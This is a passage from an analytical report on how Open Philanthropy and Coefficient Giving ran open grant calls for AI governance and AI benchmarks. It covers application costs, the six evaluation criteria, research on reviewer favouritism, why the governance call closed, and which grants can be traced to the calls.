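Investigations add the same number of hours to both columns. If staff spent 20 hours investigating each of 50 proposals, the totals per grant would rise to 65 and 125 hours.

The short first form saves time only if applicants keep it short. If they spent 3.4 hours on it on average, it would save nothing, and Gross and Bergstrom cite experience in Australia and the United States that suggests people do put extra work into short forms. The suggested hour also left out the time needed to think of a plan. Someone at a think tank may have one ready, while a lawyer or engineer from another field might need several days of reading first. So the official figure is probably too low, especially for newcomers.

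Staff save time too. If a form takes 15 minutes to read and a proposal takes two hours, they would read for 550 hours instead of 2,000. But they will make more mistakes. If 60 of the 1,000 projects deserved a grant and staff recognised 80% of them from the first form, they would reject 12 good projects and probably never find out. A funder could check for such mistakes by inviting 20 applicants it had narrowly rejected to write full proposals, which would take them about 80 hours in total.

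### The six criteria

Suppose a hospital safety officer wants to design a confidential scheme through which employees of AI companies can report near misses. Staff would have judged the application on six criteria:

- Theory of change is the account of how the work would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. The officer would have to explain who would read the reports and what those readers could do about them.
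- Track record means success with similar projects or other signs of promise. A reporting scheme that the officer had run at a hospital should count.
- Strategic judgment is the ability to make good decisions under uncertainty or time pressure. Staff also valued "reasoning transparency", roughly showing how confident you are and why, and "scope sensitivity", or giving more weight to problems that are larger.
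- Project risks are the ways in which the project could fail or do harm. Staff wanted applicants to pick out the serious ones, such as a leak that exposes an employee, and not to list everything that might go wrong.
- Cost-effectiveness depends on whether the budget is reasonable for what the project would achieve. Staff included costs to other people, such as the time of evaluators and collaborators.
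- Scale is the size of the grant. For a first grant, the funder typically preferred $200,000–$2 million a year for one or two years.

A typical first grant could total from $200,000 to $4 million, with no fixed maximum. The funder treated the first grant partly as a trial. Staff would consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, once they had evidence of success, and they might add money early if the results were clear.

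Staff used the first form mainly to judge theory of change, track record and strategic judgment. The last two concern the applicant more than the project. The safety officer might have a cheap plan and an excellent grasp of what could go wrong, but staff would have looked closely at those strengths only if the officer passed this first stage, which depended heavily on reputation and reasoning style.

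The funder judged applications "holistically" and did not publish weights for its criteria, so applicants couldn't know whether a very good plan would make up for a limited track record. Staff could instead have scored each criterion separately before discussing a proposal. They could still overrule the total, but having to explain why would make it harder to favour an applicant for reasons unrelated to the criteria. But applicants would tailor their proposals to the scoring sheet, and a score of 3 out of 5 for strategic judgment may look more exact than it is.

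Staff also set no fixed number of grants and intended to fund every application above their bar. In principle, this avoids much of the waste in Gross and Bergstrom's model, because applicants don't have to outrank one another. But staff time was limited, and in October 2024 staff raised the bar because too many people had applied.

### Rules that may favour people the funder knows

Several of the call's rules probably favored applicants already in the field. None is unreasonable, and most could be kept in a milder form.

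Asking for a track record makes sense because past work is easy-to-gather evidence about future work. But staff may not know how to judge a newcomer's record from another profession. Running a good reporting scheme in a hospital is hard, but a grantmaker who has never worked in a hospital may be more impressed by a paper from a familiar think tank.

Early luck can also affect an applicant's later funding. Williams, in *Study*, describes research by Thijs Bol and colleagues on applicants for an early-career science award. Those who scored just below the funding line won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they were less likely to apply for other funding. If a funder treats earlier grants as part of an applicant's record, one narrow rejection could hurt their chances for years. The best remedy is probably to look at a sample of the applicant's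 work, or to pay for a small trial before deciding on the full project.

Open Philanthropy preferred established institutions because they can help with research. Faster payment was not a reason, since individuals get their money sooner than universities. But a newcomer may need contacts to find a host, and the open call was supposed to make those contacts unnecessary. Staff could let people apply alone and introduce the successful ones to possible hosts during the investigation.

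Applicants who knew the funder's outlook were also more likely to aim at the right risks, which saved everyone time. But staff are most at risk of rewarding the right vocabulary over real expertise at the first form, when they have little else to go on. The funder already allowed itself to consult outside advisors, so it could ask a specialist from the applicant's own profession to check the substance. A safety officer's plan, for example, would go to somebody who had run similar schemes.

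The size floor exists because a small grant can take nearly as much staff time as a large one. In 2025 the funder listed five other funders that might support projects below its $200,000 floor, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. People could still apply for less if other funders had rejected them. Newcomers often need only a small amount to test an idea, so many of the most natural first projects had to be rejected elsewhere before they were eligible for the call. The rule also gave people a reason to ask for more than they needed. Coefficient Giving allows some senior staff to recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without the standard approval process. Reserving part of that pool for first-time applicants would be a simple remedy.

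Previous grantees could go straight to their last investigator, who already knew their work, so a standard form would have wasted both sides' time. But a grantee who can ask whether an idea is of interest has a large advantage over a stranger who has to guess and won't hear why the guess was wrong. The grantee can drop a bad idea after one email and work on a better one. Staff could offer newcomers something similar by answering questions in a monthly public session, or by giving two sentences of feedback to first-time applicants who came close.

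These are only likely effects. Who actually received the money is a separate question, which depends on the grants themselves.

### Do reviewers favour people they are tied to?

The best evidence comes from public science funding, where researchers have been able to compare applicants who knew a reviewer with applicants who didn't.

Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, studied 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council refused to release its reviewers' scores until a court ruled that they were official documents. Five reviewers had rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's productivity by adding up the impact factors of the journals that had published the applicant's papers. An impact factor is roughly how often other scientists cite a journal's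 average paper in a year. Wennerås and Wold then used regression to estimate what besides productivity had affected the scores.

Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than equally productive applicants of the same sex without one. An applicant with no tie would have needed 67 more impact points (confidence interval 29 to 105) to make up the difference, and the average applicant had 40. The council did not let reviewers score people they were tied to, so the extra points came from the other committee members.

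The study was small, and only 12–13% of applicants, about 14 people, had a tie. The regression also explained less than half of the variation in scores. Someone who trained in a leading research group may be better in ways that a list of publications doesn't capture.

In *Connections and Scientific Grants* (2008), Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis on a set of Swedish grant applications, which Hu and Huang (2022) put at 280. The earlier penalty for women had become a bonus of about 10%, but applicants with a tie to a reviewer still scored about 15% higher. The Swedish Research Council replied in Läkartidningen, a Swedish medical journal, that such a link between ties and scores could exist without nepotism and that further studies would be needed to establish the cause.

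A much larger American study, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), separated reviewers' favouritism from their knowledge. Li matched almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good scientists get cited more, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

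Each extra permanent member who was related to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, so a 20% chance would become about 20.6%. But related reviewers were also better at recognising good work. Li could test this because many applicants later published the research they had proposed even when NIH turned them down. If committees had treated related applicants like strangers, the quality of the research they funded, measured by publications and citations, would have fallen by 2–3%. The final version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concluded slightly more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

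That calculation leaves out people who never apply. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that a field that looks like a club may discourage minority students or those from rural institutions from entering it.

Hu and Huang's study of China's main fund for basic science is less reassuring. They used the names of about 9,000 panel members and records of over 230,000 grants, and counted researchers as connected to a panel member if the two had worked on a grant together. Connected researchers won more than twice as many grants when that person sat on a panel in the year they applied. The effect was much smaller in other years, and it almost disappeared when the person was judging a different field or type of grant. A researcher's ability doesn't depend on whether a colleague is on a panel that year, so favouritism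 is the most likely explanation. Connected winners also went on to publish 9% fewer first-author papers than unconnected winners.

The closeness of the tie may explain part of the difference between the American and Chinese results. *The determinants of academic career advancement* (2018) summarises research by Zinovyeva and Bagues on academic promotions in Spain. Successful candidates with strong ties to an evaluator, such as a shared university or joint research, performed worse than others both before and after promotion. Those with weak ties went on to do better than those with none. Citing someone's work is a fairly weak tie, while sharing a grant is a strong one. So it may help if a reviewer knows an applicant's work, but hurt if the two are close colleagues.

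### How far this applies to foundation staff

Staff at a foundation aren't competing for the grants they award, which removes one source of bias. Sandström and Hällsten similarly suggested that non-researchers lead the review in Sweden. The research council objected that a recent evaluation of the European Research Council had recommended leaving the job to established scientists.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that investigators are often closely connected to the funders and grantees in their field. They must disclose family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and other possible conflicts, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends what to do. Sometimes telling the other approvers is enough, but the team can also bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant.

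Public science funders tend to have firmer rules. NIH bars reviewers who work at the applicant's institution or have collaborated with a leading member of the project in the past three years, according to *The CTSA External Reviewer Exchange Consortium (CEREC)*. The Swiss National Science Foundation checks for joint publications over five years, according to *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*. Coefficient Giving's approach depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, and in a field as small as AI governance, there may not be one. The Swedish fellowships also suggest that removing a reviewer with ties to an applicant may not be enough, because colleagues can still favor the applicant for that reviewer's sake.

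An investigator has more influence on a decision than one reviewer out of five, because the investigator writes the case for the grant, often for a single approver. This makes a biased investigator more harmful and a well-informed one more useful. Investigators also ask other people about applicants, and they should choose at least some of these referees independently of the applicant. The Swiss foundation used to let applicants suggest reviewers, and *Potential bias in peer review of grant applications* found that scores varied with who had nominated the reviewer, even after adjusting for other factors.

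The biggest gap is the lack of a good measure of success in AI governance. Li could count citations, but how often a policy paper or memo is cited may not reflect whether it changes law or policy. Knowledge seems to outweigh bias at NIH, but that isn't enough to assume the same of Open Philanthropy's staff.

A funder could still test for favouritism. It could take 100 old first forms, remove the names and employers, and ask someone with no ties to the applicants to score only the theory of change. At 15 minutes a form, this would take 25 hours. Staff could then compare these scores with scores for the same forms with the names left on. If applicants the staff knew did better only when their names were showing, favouritism would be the likely reason, since a name shouldn't affect how plausible a plan is.

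## Raising the bar and closing a call

Three months after opening the governance call, Open Philanthropy's staff no longer had enough time to screen applications carefully. They first responded by rejecting more of them. About 15 months later, they closed the call and spent the time looking for grantees themselves.

### The notice of October 2024

Julian Hazell's *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024) introduced the call on 17 July. Staff hoped to keep it open indefinitely, but warned that they might have to pause it if they couldn't evaluate applications properly. On 16 October Coefficient Giving announced that the number of strong applications had overwhelmed its staff. Instead of closing the call, it raised the bar for both the first form and the full proposal, so staff would reject some applications that they would previously have advanced. They did not say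 how many people had applied or how much higher the new bar was. The notice was still up in September 2025, so the higher bar may have applied for most of the call's life.

Telling applicants about the higher bar was fair, but the same proposal might have advanced in September and failed in November. That gave early applicants an advantage, and people who hear about a call in its first weeks probably already follow the funder.

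Raising the bar helps a lot when staff lack time for investigations, but hardly at all when they are struggling to read the first forms. In an invented example, staff receive 100 first forms a month and read each in 15 minutes. They invite 20 full proposals, which take two hours each to assess, and investigate eight projects for 40 hours each, for a total of 385 hours a month. If they invite only 12 proposals and investigate five projects, the total falls to 249 hours. Doing three fewer investigations accounts for 120 of the 136 hours saved, and reading the first forms still takes 25 hours.

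### Other ways to handle too many applications

| Response | Effect on applicants | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the bar | Anyone can still apply, but later applicants have worse odds | Staff investigate fewer projects and rely more on first impressions |
| Pause the call | Urgent projects have to look elsewhere | Staff catch up, but may face a surge when they reopen |
| Set a deadline | People know when to apply, but those who hear late miss out | Staff can compare all the proposals, though many arrive in the last few days |
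| Fund in rounds | People who miss one round can wait for the next | Staff can compare proposals and improve the instructions between rounds |
| Hire more staff | Waits stay long until the new people are ready | Quality depends on training and supervision |
| Use outside reviewers | A specialist may read the proposal, but more people see it | Reviewers add expertise, but know less about the funder's other grants |

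Coefficient Giving's effective giving team held its first open call in 2025 and ran another in 2026 as a single round. Coefficient Giving set a deadline of 26 June, stopped answering questions after 15 June and aimed to tell all applicants the result by the end of August. It gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback because it expected too many of them. The capacity-building team has kept its call open all year, but its decisions have become slower, which is a seventh option that a funder can end up taking without choosing it.

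The funder had plenty of money, but its teams routinely hired fewer people than they had planned. In May 2026, they had just extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published that month, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Muehlhauser thought some generalist jobs suited people straight out of university, but the teams could take on only so many such hires before they needed more experienced managers.

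A commenter on the post asked why Coefficient Giving didn't copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which takes on grantmakers for a month or two. The commenter, who had been one of them, named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million well. The commenter argued that if good grants are that easy to find, Coefficient Giving should be able to find them too, and that if they are hard to find, SFF may be doing harm.

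Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can have a funding gap even when his colleagues think highly of it. It may want a wider range of donors, or its next project may fall below the funder's bar. Staff may also have funded it too recently to justify another investigation, or it may be in a queue for review that they can't get to soon. He was happy with many of SFF's grantees, but in some cases he knew of specific reasons for doubt and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same decisions.

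The last two of Muehlhauser's reasons are staff shortages, so they support the commenter's point. Temporary reviewers could probably handle a renewal for a well-known organisation or a proposal in a field they know well. They would be less useful for a project in a sensitive policy area, where much of the relevant information is private.

Rounds would probably have suited the governance call better than a bar that stayed high for a year or more. Two rounds a year would have let staff judge early and late applicants by the same standard and plan their other work around the deadlines. The main drawback is delay, so staff would have needed a way to fund urgent proposals between rounds.

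### Why the governance call closed

Coefficient Giving's call closed on 25 January 2026. An online opportunities board for people interested in effective altruism had listed that deadline beforehand, so at least some applicants had warning.

Coefficient Giving wrote that it was excited about the applications it had funded and expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026. But it had decided to shift staff time from the call to "proactively identifying and addressing gaps" that might be critical. It said it would probably open more governance calls, but hadn't decided when. In March Berger also listed more proactive grantmaking, aimed at the most important gaps, among the whole organisation's goals for the year.

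Staff did not say whether the quality of applications had fallen, and they did not publish the number of applications, the number of grants or the total awarded through the call. Without these figures, the closure does not show whether the call worked well or mostly produced proposals staff could do without.

In the Coefficient Giving post eight weeks before the closure, Muehlhauser blamed gaps in the field on a lack of promising applications, but he was describing funders in general, not this call. In May he wrote that many critical gaps remained for which his team had not received good applications. He also wrote that the team had to close the call to make the shift and would have preferred to have enough staff to do both.

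This is consistent with the October 2024 notice, even though staff were thrilled at the time by the number of strong applications. A call can attract 50 good proposals and still leave a gap if none is for, say, a credible scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, one of the projects Muehlhauser wanted somebody to start. So the problem was probably more the choice of projects than the quality of the proposals, though only the funder can check this.

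The decision is puzzling because a funder with unspent money and too few staff gave up the method that takes less staff time. Muehlhauser acknowledged that working out what is missing and recruiting a founder takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications. He also said that when the team hires one grantmaker too few, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

Staff must have expected the money to do much more good in grants to recruited founders than through an open call. Suppose the time needed to grant $3 million through an open call would produce only $1 million in grants to recruited founders. If staff time is the only limit, the switch is worthwhile only if each dollar does more than three times as much good. That is plausible for some gaps in the field. The first organisation able to verify an agreement between the United States and China might easily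 do more good than three further papers on liability.

But a recruited founder usually has no record of running the project, and staff who have designed a project and picked its leader may find it hard to see its faults. Staff also lose the unexpected ideas that an open call can bring in.

### Two calls that ended differently

The 2023 benchmark call ended more simply, after Open Philanthropy had committed the $25 million. When a call ends because the money has gone to good projects, rejected applicants may be disappointed but have little reason to feel misled.

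The forecasting call sought AI systems that make better forecasts or help people reason well about important decisions. Coefficient Giving planned to award $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million, for proposals received by 6 February 2026. It closed the call on schedule the next day, but on 25 February it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. Staff contacted the applicants and continued to evaluate their proposals, but expected to fund fewer projects than they had announced.

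Staff had promised replies within six to eight weeks, so anyone who applied near the deadline was still waiting when their chances of funding changed. The first form was short, which limited the wasted work, but some applicants may have turned down other money or kept a team together while they waited. A funder can avoid this by setting aside the announced budget before it opens a call, so that a later change of strategy affects only the next call. It would lose some flexibility, but that seems fair when it is asking strangers to do unpaid work.

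### Growth and new calls in 2026

The funder's AI giving grew quickly after the governance call closed. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving announced it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The largest grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, an existing grantee that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, received more than $70 million over two years.

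These figures don't list governance separately, so they can't confirm January's prediction that governance giving would grow. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, but didn't give a separate figure for governance either. The funder recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which is one sign of expansion.

Staff had shortened their investigations, but their time was still the main constraint. They expected to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on their top priorities. So a funder can multiply its budget without making it easier for an unknown applicant to get serious consideration.

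Meanwhile, other teams at Coefficient Giving opened new calls, most with limits that make the work easier to manage. The biosecurity team's call asked for at most 500 words by 11 May 2026. Coefficient Giving encouraged people to apply even with unfinished plans, because it had noticed that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask for money. The team expected to make over $100 million in grants that year, through the call and otherwise, and had passed $150 million by September.

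The call on global health and advanced AI matched the process to the size of the grant. According to Mousa, applicants seeking less than $100,000 could expect an answer as soon as possible. For $100,000 to $1 million, staff might ask questions or decide directly. For larger amounts, they reviewed initial forms monthly and invited some applicants to write full proposals. This seems a sensible way to spend less time on small grants. But a commenter asked how much of an applicant's case had to fit into the form's 2,000 characters, which matters a lot if staff may decide on the form alone.

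A September call in global health addressed the shortage of grantmakers more directly. Coefficient Giving invited proposals for "Launchpad Funds", which would raise money from other donors and choose grantees themselves. It expected to support at least 13 of them, with grants from $200,000 to more than $50 million. A similar fund for AI governance could reopen a public route to funding without using much of Coefficient Giving's staff time, although it would also need to find experienced grantmakers.

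### What Project Tailwind offers

Project Tailwind is the funder's main new open call on AI. It is for founders, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months
- $2 million to $20 million to launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months
- $20 million to $200 million or more for an exceptional founding team or an organisation with a strong record

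Founders don't need a legal entity for the smallest grants. They can ask for the next size up as soon as the work is going well, perhaps after three months. Staff ask promising candidates to send a proposal and may invite the strongest straight to a short pitch meeting.

Judging by the rules, staff learned from the governance call, where they had planned to answer everyone. This time Coefficient Giving warned that it did not expect to reply to every submission and might stop accepting them if too many arrived. It automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems flag as AI-generated.

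Filtering out AI-written proposals is understandable, since a chatbot can produce a hundred plausible ones in an afternoon. But detection software makes mistakes, and an applicant who wrote every word may never learn why nobody replied. Staff could catch some of these mistakes by reading a random sample of rejected submissions each month.

### Routes open to a governance applicant now

In mid-November 2026, almost ten months after the closure, Coefficient Giving had no AI governance call open. A governance applicant could still try these routes:

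| Route | What it might fund | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Project Tailwind | A new organisation, or a new team at an existing one | Describes its scope as technical safety, security and field-building |
| Capacity-building call | Governance courses, fellowships, events and media | Not mainly for research or policy work itself |
| Career development and transition funding | One person's degree, training or self-study | Does not support an organisation's projects |
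| Programs and events | Events on catastrophic risks more broadly | Does not fund policy research as such |
| A previous investigator | Renewals and new projects | Only for existing grantees |
| A direct enquiry | Anything that fits one of the funds | Staff rarely fund these and may not reply |

Someone who wants to start an organization that audits AI companies should probably try Project Tailwind, because it is looking for people with auditing experience and accepts ideas that aren't on its list.

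The biggest gap is for established organisations that are new to the funder and want to do policy research. Suppose a think tank needs $600,000 to draft rules for reporting AI accidents. The project would have fitted the governance call well. But the think tank isn't a new organisation, the project isn't a training programme, and there is no previous investigator to email, so the think tank's best option at Coefficient Giving is a direct enquiry.

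Other funders cover part of this gap, mainly for smaller projects. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* is always open and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, rarely more than $300,000. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of funders in the field, also lists Manifund, a platform where independent regrantors can approve grants within days. For larger policy projects, Astralis Foundation's call on middle powers was a good match until it closed on 23 October. Hazell, who announced the 2024 governance call, drafted the Astralis call with one other person.

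Applying to several funders involves repetitive work. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post by people creating a public database of AI safety projects that need money, describes applicants filling in five funders' slightly different forms, which all ask the same questions. The post predicts that large funders will absorb much of the new money and says they are best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks. Its writers are promoting their own alternative, but Coefficient Giving's recent grants fit the description fairly well. The think tank could ask a smaller funder for $150,000 to draft the most urgent part of the rules, then use the result to approach Coefficient Giving.

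## Judging whether the calls broadened the field

Coefficient Giving closed the governance call without publishing a list of winners, so outsiders have to assemble one from individual grant notices. The notices suggest that much of the money from the 2023 benchmark call went to researchers Open Philanthropy hadn't funded before. So few grants can be traced to the governance call that almost any conclusion about it is a guess. Even a complete list of winners would leave out unsuccessful applicants, who matter a lot if the aim is to bring newcomers into the field.

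### Who applied

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published the number of applicants to the governance call, or a breakdown of them by country, profession or earlier funding. In October 2024 it reported that the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff, but that doesn't show how many there were, since a small team might struggle with even 300. The call encouraged people from diverse backgrounds to apply, especially women and people of colour, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

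There is almost as little public information about the benchmark call. Coefficient Giving disclosed the total amount granted and pointed to some examples, but didn't say how many people applied. Cotra's recollection that many academics applied is almost the only evidence outsiders have.

Other funders publish more. UK AISI's figures for the Alignment Project work out at fewer than two applications per institution, so the project must have reached well beyond a handful of favoured laboratories. But AISI didn't report how many applicants had worked on alignment before, and a call that attracts applicants from 42 countries could still give nearly all its money to applicants in two of them.

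A funder could collect the missing data by asking on the first form whether it has funded the applicant or their employer before. Before reading the plan, a staff member could also note whether anyone on the team already knows the applicant. If that takes a minute per form, 1,000 forms would take about 17 hours. The funder could then publish how many previous grantees, other acquaintances and strangers passed each stage, without identifying anyone.

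### Grants from the governance call

At least two Good Ventures notices describe the governance call as one for "projects related to the responsible governance of AI", and Longterm Wiki attributes a third grant to the call.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date | Other support from the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Research on international AI governance and frontier companies | $443,732 | April 2025 | March 2022 |
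| Speculative Technologies | A 15-week AI safety leadership course | $500,000 | Around early 2025 | $250,000 under innovation policy |
| University of Illinois, for Daniel Kang | Zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits | $615,000 | February 2025 | Benchmark grant, January 2024 |

The Carnegie Endowment is a long-established American think tank. According to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*, Matt Sheehan leads the project. The earlier support went to the same institution, but Good Ventures doesn't say who led that work, so it's unclear whether Sheehan benefited from it.

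Whether Speculative Technologies counts as a first-time grantee may depend on how the term is defined. Good Ventures mentions no earlier support in its notice of the leadership course. But Speculative Technologies also received $250,000 for Brains, which trains people to lead ambitious research programmes, and Good Ventures classes that grant as innovation policy. Assuming the Brains grant came first, Speculative Technologies was new to the funder's AI programme but had already received funding from it for other work.

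All three grantees had received grants before. One of them, which received 32% of the $1.56 million, had no earlier AI grants, so it counts as a first-time grantee if only AI grants are considered.

Three grants are far too few to judge a call that ran for 18 months. Even if half of all its grants went to newcomers, three picked at random would all have gone to earlier grantees one time in eight. The call presumably funded many more than three projects, since it overwhelmed its staff. Some of those grants may have notices that don't mention the call, and the public database generally leaves out grants funded by donors other than Good Ventures.

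### Grants from the benchmark call

The record for the 2023 benchmark call is much better. At least six grants came through it besides the nine discussed earlier. The largest went to the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit best known for repeating published studies to check their results. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* describes a two-year project on how well language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research.

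Two of the six concern AI research itself. The Algorithmic Research Group, a small research organisation, is testing how much agents could speed up AI research, according to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*. At Stanford, Tatsunori Hashimoto planned a large experiment on how well agents come up with research ideas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*.

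The others are Kang's second hacking grant, a data science benchmark described in Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark*, and a test of forecasting skill described in Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute*. Dates for two of the original nine come from Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* and *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*. Where the table gives only a year, that year is inferred from the dates of the call.

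| Recipient and project lead | Amount | Date | Earlier support mentioned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | None | Good Ventures |
| New York University, Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | None | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland, Yizheng Chen | $1,721,079 | 2024 | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | None | Good Ventures |
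| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | September 2023 | Good Ventures |
| Princeton, Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | None | Good Ventures |
| Stanford, Tatsunori Hashimoto | $880,000 | 2024 | None | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton, Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | 2024 | None | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois Foundation, Daniel Kang | $800,000 | January 2024 | None | Open Philanthropy |
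| UC Berkeley, Koushik Sen | $739,866 | 2024 | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon, Graham Neubig | $547,452 | March 2024 | None | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke | $517,693 | 2024 | None | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli, Paul Bricman | $400,000 | 2024 | None | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | $265,000 | April 2025 | January 2024 | Good Ventures |
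| Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | 2024 | None | Good Ventures |

Without Kang's 2025 grant, which came after the call had closed, these grants total $15.4 million, about 62% of the $25 million. The table is missing at least one important grant. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected* lists the biology benchmark LAB-Bench among those the call funded, but no project in the table matches it.

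Another likely candidate is a grant of about $829,000 to Friedrich Schiller University Jena in Germany, where Kevin Jablonka's team planned to test whether AI agents could solve problems about the structure of organic molecules. Its purpose closely fits the benchmark call, but Open Philanthropy listed it without naming a call, so it isn't in the count.

### How many were new to the funder

For 13 of the 15 grants, totaling $13.2 million, it is clear whether the notice mentions earlier support. Only the notices for the Algorithmic Research Group's grant and Kang's second grant mention any. If the other 11 grants all went to first-time grantees, those grantees received 85% of the 13 grants and 90% of the money.

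That is probably too high. Liang was already a leading AI researcher and may well have had an earlier grant that the notice omits. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the expert panel that Coefficient Giving funded through the companion call, and staff had cited its 2022 forecasting tournament when they wrote the benchmark call.

Counting by institution lowers the share much more. Princeton and Stanford each received two grants through this one call, and none of the four notices mentions the other grant to the same university. So a notice that mentions no earlier support is weak evidence that the institution had none. Open Philanthropy had put hundreds of millions of dollars into scientific research since 2014, and some of that very likely went to these universities.

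| Who had earlier support | New by number | New by money |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recipients whose notices mention it | 11 of 13 (85%) | 90% |
| Liang and the Forecasting Research Institute as well | 9 of 13 (69%) | 67% |
| All six universities too, in any field | 2 of 13 (15%) | 16% |

The last row is an extreme case and a bad measure of whether the field grew. A Stanford professor who starts studying dangerous AI capabilities is new to the field even if a Stanford biologist got a grant from the same funder years earlier. Counting by person makes more sense, and by that count most of the project leaders were probably new to the funder.

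The untraced money makes the newcomers' share of the total very uncertain. Their share would be about 35% if Liang, the Forecasting Research Institute, everyone whose status is unclear and everyone who received the untraced money were all earlier grantees, and about 95% if only the two grantees whose notices mention earlier support had received any.

Coefficient Giving already knew the work of some first-time grantees. Its call gave WebArena and MLAgentBench as examples of eligible projects, and ReAct and Reflexion as examples of work on agent design that it wouldn't fund. Neubig co-authored WebArena, Liang co-authored MLAgentBench, and Narasimhan co-authored both ReAct and Reflexion. Their three grants total $4.5 million, and staff could have emailed all three researchers without an open call. But the call may have shown that they were willing to spend time on the kind of benchmark it was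 meant to fund, which staff couldn't have learned from their papers.

The Center for Open Science is a more convincing example of an organization the calls discovered, because few people looking for AI safety researchers would have started there. Staff may have invited it to apply, however.

### Governance grants whose notices name no call

A natural comparison is with governance grants from about the same time whose notices don't mention a call.

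| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date | Earlier support mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | Technical AI governance programme | $5,423,018 | March 2025 | None |
| GovAI | General support, in two grants | $2,995,207 | February 2025 | November 2024 |
| GovAI | General support | $2,800,000 | June 2025 | May 2025 |
| Tony Blair Institute | Papers, roundtables and policy briefings | $636,000 | 2024 or 2025 | None |
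| Training for Good | EU policy fellowship and running costs | $461,069 | January 2025 | None |
| AI Standards Lab | Standards and risk management frameworks | $200,000 | 2024 or 2025 | None |

Together they total $12.5 million, about eight times the combined value of the three grants traced to the governance call. The largest pays for postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty over four years, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

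GovAI is the clearest case of an established grantee whose support continued outside the call. Good Ventures notes that GovAI's February grants followed support in November, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* refers to further support in May. Open Philanthropy told previous grantees to contact their investigator before filling in the call's form, so continued support outside the call is roughly what one would expect.

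Four of the six notices mention no earlier support, while all three recipients traced to the governance call seem to have had some. This is only weak evidence that the funder's own search is better than its open call at finding newcomers, because a notice can leave out earlier support. The notice for Speculative Technologies doesn't mention any, and its other grant only turns up in a separate search. Oxford's programme may not have been new to the funder, since Open Philanthropy had also recommended $35,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for research at the same Oxford initiative.

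A recipient may also have applied through the call even if its grant lacks the label. The Tony Blair Institute's grant, in Open Philanthropy's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives*, was worth $318,000 a year, well within the call's usual range. The $200,000 grant in Open Philanthropy's *AI Standards Lab — AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks* was exactly at the bottom of that range. Training programmes were eligible, so the fellowship in Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* might have come through the call. Even Oxford's grant, at about $1.4 million a year, was within the annual range, although four years would have been unusually long for a first grant.

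If the Tony Blair Institute and AI Standards Lab were the only members of the other group that had in fact applied through the call, the call's count of apparent newcomers would rise from none of three to two of five, and the other group's would fall from four of six to two of four. Two missing labels could therefore remove most of the difference, and only Coefficient Giving can say whether they are missing.

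### Why the share of grants can mislead

Even a complete and correctly labelled list would be easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people answer a call, and staff already know 200 of them.

| | Known to staff | Strangers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
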